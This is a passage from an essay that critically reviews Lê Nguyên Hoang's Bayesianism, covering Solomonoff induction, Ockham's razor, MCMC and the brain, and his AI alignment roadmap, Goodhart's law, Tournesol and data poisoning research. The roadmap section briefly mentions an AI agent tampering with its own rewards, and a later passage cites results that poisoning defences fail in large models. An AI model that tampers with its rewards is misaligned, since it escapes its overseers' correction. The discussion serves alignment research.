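Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the scheme rigorous around 1970 by using a wider list, which includes programs that may get stuck and never output another bit. A computer can approach their probabilities from below, but there may be no way to tell how close it has come. The weighted average of everything on this list is also on the list. But to predict the next bit, the scheme has to divide one such average by another, and this ratio can move up or down as the calculation continues. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a computer cannot approach these predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof and concludes that Putnam's argument still applies to the wider list.

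He also asks why a list of computable theories should count as universal. One possible reason is that nature is computable, but that is an assumption about the world. Rathmanner and Hutter consider it a very safe assumption, since computers can simulate every known physical law, given a source of random numbers for quantum mechanics. They add that if any computable method predicts well in an uncomputable world, Solomonoff's scheme will too.

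The other possible reason is that people can only use computable methods, so a method that predicts about as well as any of them is as good as anyone could ask for. The 100-bit guarantee supports this, because it holds against every computable predictor on every string, whether or not any theory is true. But the scheme itself is not computable, so by the same reasoning people cannot use it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction, and that anyone who builds a working method must decide which patterns it will favour. Hoang proposes approximating pure Bayesianism, but the guarantee applies only to the ideal. The publisher's phrase "universal and complete" therefore describes a standard that no working method can meet.

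### Does the scheme justify Ockham's razor?

Ockham's razor is named after the medieval friar William of Ockham. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, treats it as a family of principles that count simplicity in a theory's favour, and thinks the central question is when and why simplicity matters. Solomonoff induction uses a prior that favours short programs by design, so it can justify the razor only if there is an independent reason for that prior.

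Rathmanner and Hutter offer a justification of Ockham's razor that starts from indifference, giving equal credence to every 100-bit string that a computer could receive as a program. A program that needs only 90 bits ignores the last ten, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the strings produce its output. A program that needs all 100 bits corresponds to a single string, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times the credence, as the formula 2⁻ⁿ requires. They regard this as a fundamental justification because it derives a preference for simplicity without assuming one.

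Five years later, Sterkenburg argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that reasoning of this kind cannot justify the razor. In his view, the apparent preference for simplicity is really an assumption that the patterns in the data are computable. The proof of the guarantee supports him, because it requires only that each theory has some positive weight w, and it then limits the excess loss to −log₂ w. Someone could give a million-bit theory a weight of 1/2 and divide the rest among the others. The scheme would still learn every computable pattern, and if the million-bit theory were true, the excess loss would be at most 1 bit. Giving short programs extra weight is justified only if the true theory is likely to have a short program. Indifference over strings does not justify the extra weight either, because the choice of language determines which theories have short programs.

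Hoang says that a version of Ockham's razor is a theorem under Bayesianism and has a one-line proof, which he deliberately withholds in his LessWrong post. Two short proofs fit that description, but both are reconstructions, and his book may use a different one.

The first candidate is that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

A theory that adds a claim to another theory can therefore never be more credible than the original. Many people violate this principle in the Linda problem, another of the book's examples, when they judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But the principle only compares theories when one implies the other, and scientists mostly use the razor to choose between rivals. By this principle, the simpler theory that scientists prefer can even be the less probable one.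 Every straight line is a special case of a parabola (one whose squared term is zero), so "the data follow a parabola or a straight line" is at least as probable as "the data follow a straight line".

The other candidate is that credences in infinitely many rival theories must sum to at most 1. No more than 1,000 of them can have a credence of 0.001 or higher, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold. Since there are only finitely many programs of each length, credence must eventually shrink towards zero as programs get longer. This is a real theorem about simplicity, but it is weak because it allows a credence of 0.9 in a million-bit theory, as long as far longer theories get very little. A commenter under the LessWrong post *A Proof of Occam's Razor* noted that the result holds however one orders the theories. If they are ranked from prettiest to ugliest, with finitely many at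 each level, the same proof shows that extremely ugly theories deserve little credence.

### The admissibility theorem

Hoang also argues for priors using a theorem that, under mild conditions, only Bayesian methods are admissible. A method is inadmissible if some other method never does worse and sometimes does better. The statistician Abraham Wald proved the main results in the 1940s.

Suppose a doctor can read a scan in three ways. A cautious reading misdiagnoses 10% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, a relaxed reading misdiagnoses 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a clumsy reading misdiagnoses 16% of each group. Tossing a coin to choose between the cautious and relaxed readings misdiagnoses 15% of each group, so the clumsy reading is inadmissible. It isn't the best choice under any prior either. If the prior probability that a patient is ill is above 50%, the cautious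 reading has the lowest expected error rate. If it is below 50%, the relaxed reading does, and at exactly 50% the two tie at 15%.

Wald showed more generally that when there are finitely many possible states of the world, every admissible method has the lowest expected loss under some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem also has to include limits of Bayesian methods. For instance, scientists often estimate a length by averaging several measurements. With normally distributed errors this is admissible, but it corresponds to spreading credence perfectly evenly over an infinite line, which no real prior can do. The average is the limit of the estimates Bayesians would make with wider and wider priors. Such limits aren't always admissible, though. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that the same averages are inadmissible when three or more quantities are estimated at once and the loss is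 the total squared error.

The theorem is good evidence that sensible methods behave as if they had a prior, but it doesn't show which prior to choose. For example, it is admissible to estimate a coin's probability of heads as 0.5 whatever the tosses show, because this estimate is exactly right when the coin is fair, and any method that matches it in that case must also ignore the tosses. This is the Bayesian method for someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair. A method based on a prior that gives more weight to long programs can also be admissible. The theorem is also about what people do rather than what they believe, so a statistician can use a method that fits some prior without holding that prior.

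### Theories as tools for prediction

In the chapter "Tout est fiction" ("Everything is fiction") of the French edition, Hoang argues that scientific theories are mostly tools for predicting past and future data, so it is pointless to debate whether their components are real and better to ask whether it is useful to think with them. He applies this to money, life and electrons. Philosophers call such a view instrumentalism. Its opponents, scientific realists, hold that successful theories are at least roughly true and that things like electrons exist.

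Solomonoff induction fits Hoang's view well. It judges a program by its length and its predictions, so positing electrons matters only if it helps shorten the program. Its guarantee does not require any program to be true. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise say that only the predictions matter from a purely practical standpoint.

Putnam, whose diagonal argument raised a problem for Solomonoff's project, also gave realists their best-known argument. He wrote in the 1970s that if electrons did not exist, it would be a miracle that theories about them predict so well. Hoang can answer that a short program that has predicted well so far will probably continue to do so, whether or not its parts refer to anything real. But this answer relies on the preference for short programs, which still needs a justification. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010) note in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical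 Methods* that philosophers have defended simple theories by arguing that they predict better. This is not enough for a realist, since a theory can predict well without being true.

Realists also point out that a good predictor can be a bad guide to action. A falling barometer predicts storms, but nobody can prevent a storm by holding the needle still. Hoang has a good reply, because the results of interventions are data too. A program that predicts what happens after someone holds the needle will soon outperform one that has only learned the correlation.

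Hoang has a harder time explaining what a credence in a theory is. In ordinary Bayesianism, P(T) is the degree of belief that T is true. If T is only a tool, P(T) has to mean something else, such as how far to rely on T's predictions. That works for forecasting the weather, but less well for Sally Clark's trial. The jury had to decide whether she had killed her sons, rather than find a useful way to predict further evidence.

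## Approximating Bayes' rule, and Hoang's work on AI safety

Nobody can calculate the credence that pure Bayesianism prescribes for a theory. Hoang concedes in *The Equation of Knowledge* that the strict version is "doomed to fail" in practice, so we can only approximate it.

Because nobody can follow Bayes' rule exactly, a Bayesian needs to explain which approximations are good. The online essay *Against strong bayesianism* quotes a reply by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that probability theory will explain the successes and failures of whatever approximation someone uses. Even if that is true, the explanation comes too late to help anyone choose an approximation.

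Partly obeying the rule can also be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the prior odds that a patient is ill are 1 to 4, and the patient gets a positive test result, which is four times as probable in ill patients as in healthy ones. The correct posterior is 50%. A doctor who ignores both the prior and the test and assumes even odds also arrives at 50%. If the doctor then uses the prior but still ignores the test, the answer drops to 20%.

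The book's best response is to score predictions. A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report their actual credence. Log loss, the score in Solomonoff's guarantee, is one example. Someone who is 70% confident of rain expects to lose 0.88 bits by saying 70% and 1.10 bits by saying 90%. With enough forecasts, anyone can compare two methods this way without knowing what an ideal Bayesian would have predicted. But the method that predicts better gets the better score even if it was designed without Bayes' rule in mind.

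### Sampling and the brain

P(D) is often the hardest part of the formula to calculate, because it requires a sum over every theory. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid this sum. An MCMC program moves at random from one theory to another, following rules that make the time it spends on each theory proportional to that theory's posterior probability in the long run.

Suppose the posteriors are 0.1 for theory A and 0.9 for theory B. At each step, the program proposes a switch to the other theory with probability 0.09. It always accepts a switch to the more probable theory, and accepts a switch to the less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of their posteriors, here 1/9. It therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.09 and from B to A with probability 0.01. Once the probabilities of being in A and B reach 0.1 and 0.9, they stay there, because 0.1 × 0.09 equals 0.9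 × 0.01. The program uses only the ratio of the posteriors, in which P(D) cancels.

The chain takes time to approach the probabilities of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. If it starts in A, the probability that it is in A after n steps is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.63 after 5 steps and 0.105 after 50. If it starts in B, the probability that it is in A after 5 steps is about 0.04. Running the program for longer removes the influence of the starting point but not that of the prior, which helped determine the 0.1 and 0.9.

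Hoang argues that brains probably run algorithms like this one, and that people who stop thinking too early stay biased towards their starting point. Psychologists have found such a bias, which they call anchoring. In an experiment from the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), Falk Lieder and colleagues found that people moved further from their starting number when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for taking longer was higher.

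A sampler that stops once further steps aren't worth the effort would behave like this, but so would any process that gradually adjusts a first guess, including one that involves no probabilities. The experiments support the idea that people stop early, but they don't show which algorithm people use, so Hoang's "probably" is too strong if it rests on anchoring alone.

The book also presents the broader hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, citing optical illusions, babies' learning and people's ability to generalise from a few examples. For instance, people tend to see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, as they should if they expect light to come from above. Such explanations are most convincing when researchers measure the prior separately, because choosing it to fit the behaviour can make many different behaviours look Bayesian.

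### Where machine learning matches Bayes' rule

Some algorithms follow Bayes' rule exactly under certain conditions. The Kalman filter, one of the book's examples of coping with limited memory, stores an estimate and its variance instead of all past measurements. If the estimate of a fixed quantity is 20 with variance 4, and a new measurement is 23 with variance 2, the filter moves the estimate to 22 and the variance to 4/3. When the errors are normally distributed, applying Bayes' rule to all the measurements would give the same result.

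The multiplicative weights algorithm keeps a weight for each of several forecasters and shrinks the weights of those who make larger errors. If it measures errors by log loss and uses a learning rate of 1, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is Bayes' rule. Hoang thinks this connection helps explain the algorithm's success. But the algorithm also works with other measures of error, and mathematicians can prove that it does nearly as well as the best forecaster without assuming any prior over the data, so Bayes' rule isn't needed to explain why it works.

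Training a neural network matches Bayes' rule more loosely. Training searches for parameters with a low loss. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood plus the negative log-prior, its minimum is the most probable setting of the parameters given the data. A Bayesian would instead average the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose the most probable setting has a posterior probability of 0.4 and predicts rain, while two others have 0.3 each and predict a dry day. The average then gives a dry day a probability of 60%. Engineers use gradient descent, which improves the parameters in small steps from a random start, and they often stop before reaching a minimum.

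Language models are also connected to Bayes' rule, because developers first train them to predict text with the lowest possible log loss. If the text consisted of records of coin tosses, the best possible model would predict each toss as a Bayesian would, with a prior that matched the mix of coins in the records. Only perfect training would guarantee this, so whether real models update this way is an empirical question.

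The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta and colleagues gave models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often began with poor priors but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues tested models on a harder task, learning a user's taste in flights from a series of choices. The models improved much less with each choice than a Bayesian would have. Training them to imitate a Bayesian program's guesses helped, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, perhaps because the guesses conveyed how uncertain to be early on. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are better evidence that ordinary training does not guarantee Bayesian updating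 than that current models fail at it.

### From belief to action

Hoang discusses moral philosophy in the book's last chapter. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. For each act, a Bayesian consequentialist multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose a safeguard would halve a 0.1% risk of a disaster that kills a million people. It saves 500 lives in expectation, so it is worth adopting if the same money would save only 100 lives elsewhere, even though the disaster almost certainly won't happen either way.

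Hoang argues that only this form of consequentialism is consistent with the laws of probability. That claim is too strong, because those laws constrain degrees of belief, not choices. Someone who always guards against the worst outcome can agree with a Bayesian about every probability and still choose differently. The argument for maximising expected value needs extra assumptions about rational preferences, such as the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One of these implies that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both. Many people violate this axiom, and some philosophers argue that doing so can be rational.

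Hoang emphasizes catastrophes whose probability is not negligible, but expected value sets no threshold below which a probability is negligible. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ lives counts as much as the certain loss of 1,000 lives. If the stakes can grow without limit, far-fetched scenarios can dominate every decision, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold would avoid this problem, but the threshold would have to be added to Bayesian consequentialism.

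Rare catastrophes also make it harder to say which approximations are good, because a method that is good enough for prediction can be dangerous for making decisions. A program that draws 1,000 independent samples has a 90% chance of never drawing an event with probability 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who puts a disaster at one in a million when the true risk is one in a thousand loses less than 0.01 bits per forecast on average under a logarithmic score, yet underestimates the expected harm by a factor of 1,000.

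### The alignment roadmap

Catastrophes caused by AI became one of Hoang's main subjects. His Science4All series on AI has an episode about a "takeoff", a rapid jump from below human ability to superintelligence. The description in BetaSeries' *De l'IA à la superintelligence* compares this jump to a time bomb, and the next episode covers five catastrophic scenarios. Hoang also helped found the Robustly Beneficial group, which met at EPFL to discuss how to make algorithms reliably good for people. According to the group's Robustly Beneficial Wiki, some consider Bayesianism the ideal form of learning, given infinite computing power. The wiki also describes it as crucial that algorithms ask for second opinions and use Bayesian principles to reason about their own ignorance.

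Hoang (2018), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, divided the problem of AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people would want them to pursue, among five imaginary characters. Erin collects data, and Dave uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely states of the world from the data. Charlie works out how desirable each state is, Bob turns these judgments into rewards, and Alice learns to act in ways that earn the rewards. Hoang describes much of the plan as speculative.

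Dave, the Bayesian, assigns probabilities to many models of the world instead of trusting one, and uses MCMC or other approximations when there are too many models to handle exactly. His models can include the possibility that someone has tampered with the data. For example, a thousand glowing reviews are weak evidence for a product if the seller might have written them all. Charlie can also use Bayesian methods to infer from people's choices what they want.

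The other tasks depend mostly on different fields. Erin needs cryptographic signatures to certify data. Charlie has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, which is a problem in voting theory. Hoang suggests giving each option the median of their scores. He also wants Charlie to estimate what people would want if they were better informed and thought more carefully, since someone may watch cat videos while wishing they preferred mathematics. Bob must keep Alice from tampering with her own rewards and give her reasons to improve the system that sets them, a form of corrigibility (openness to correction). Hoang admits that nobody knows how to do this. Alice has to explore safely, and a system that makes billions of decisions a day would make thousands of mistakes a day even with an error rate of one in a million.

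Bayesian reasoning most needs help when someone may have manipulated the data. To calculate how probable the data are if someone hacked them, a Bayesian needs a model of the hacker, who can then choose an attack to which the model assigns a low probability. Robust statistics limits how much harm any attack can do, without requiring a model of the attacker. If nine honest people report numbers between 4 and 6 and one liar reports a billion, the mean is about 100 million, but the median stays between 4 and 6.

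### Goodhart's law

Bob's task is hard partly because of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine when this is true. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an error, and study what happens to the goal as someone selects options with higher and higher measures. One of their examples is a video platform that maximises watch time, which may once have tracked what was good for viewers. They write that Google delayed the paper, while one of them worked there, because it named YouTube.

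The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are much more common than huge values of the goal, the correlation can become negative, and further optimisation does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that in such cases, even an overall correlation of 0.99 may not justify selecting more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

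These results require only ordinary probability theory, not Bayesianism, but a Bayesian can use them. Suppose the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an option's measure is 4, its expected true value is only 2, since on average half of a high score is error. A higher measure still means a higher expected value. Suppose instead that one option in a thousand has a faulty measurement that adds 100 points. The top-scoring option will probably be a faulty one, and its score is much weaker evidence of its value than it seems. A system that maximises the expected goal given the measure, rather than the measure itself, would take this into account. This is an example of reasoning about one's own ignorance, but it works only if the system has a realistic model of the measurement errors.

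Even knowing how common large errors are may not be enough. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of their examples, large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, so maximising the measure pushes the expected goal towards its minimum. The expected goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the reverse of what the earlier results would suggest.

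### Tournesol and recent work

Hoang co-founded Tournesol, a non-profit platform where people judge which of two YouTube videos should be recommended more widely. The platform turns these judgments into public scores. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has run the platform since September 2023.

The most Bayesian step is learning each user's preferences. A user compares two videos on a scale from −10 to 10, and the software looks for the scores that are most probable given the user's ratings and a normally distributed prior centred on zero. With Tournesol's settings, a user whose only rating is a 10 gets initial scores of 5 and −5 for the two videos. Without the prior, that rating would push the scores infinitely far apart. As in ordinary neural network training, the software keeps only the most probable scores, though it also estimates their uncertainty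 and gives uncertain scores less influence.

Other steps protect the platform from fake accounts. Tournesol trusts users with email addresses from domains where it is hard to create many accounts, and these users can vouch for others. Hoang and colleagues prove that a user can create only a limited amount of trust by vouching, which at Tournesol's settings is four times their own. Users with little trust still get a vote, but the software caps the extra influence they receive on each video at 2 units plus 10% of the trust of those who rated it. It then uses methods related to the median to combine users' scores, which limits the effect of any one person. These protections come from computer security and voting theory, and they don't depend on Bayesianism being true.

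Some of Hoang's work in 2025 addressed a problem with how developers train language models on human preferences. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), Bareilles, Fageot, Hoang and colleagues trained six Llama models on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Sometimes the training lowered the preferred answer's score. For example, if its probability falls from 10% to 8% while the other answer's falls from 5% to 2%, the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than before but is less likely to give it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a comparison with a very small weight never reduces the preferred answer's lead, but stronger guarantees need extra conditions. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) uses Bayesian priors about which options are similar, so that a judgment about one option can inform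 the scores of others that nobody has compared. It gives conditions under which the algorithm's scores still respond sensibly to new comparisons.

Hoang became an assistant professor at Télécom Paris in 2026. According to Télécom Paris, he works on AI governance and cybersecurity, and is especially interested in how far malicious actors can corrupt recommendation systems and AI agents by poisoning the data they learn from. He also wants people to work together to design algorithms that comply with democratic norms. Someone could share these concerns and still reject Bayesianism.

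Data poisoning also complicates the idea that more powerful learning brings machines closer to ideal reasoning. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) studies two simple kinds of model and shows that leading defences against poisoned data offer no guarantee once a model has enough parameters. The threshold is 169 times the square of the ratio of honest to poisoned examples. With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters, however much data the developers collect.
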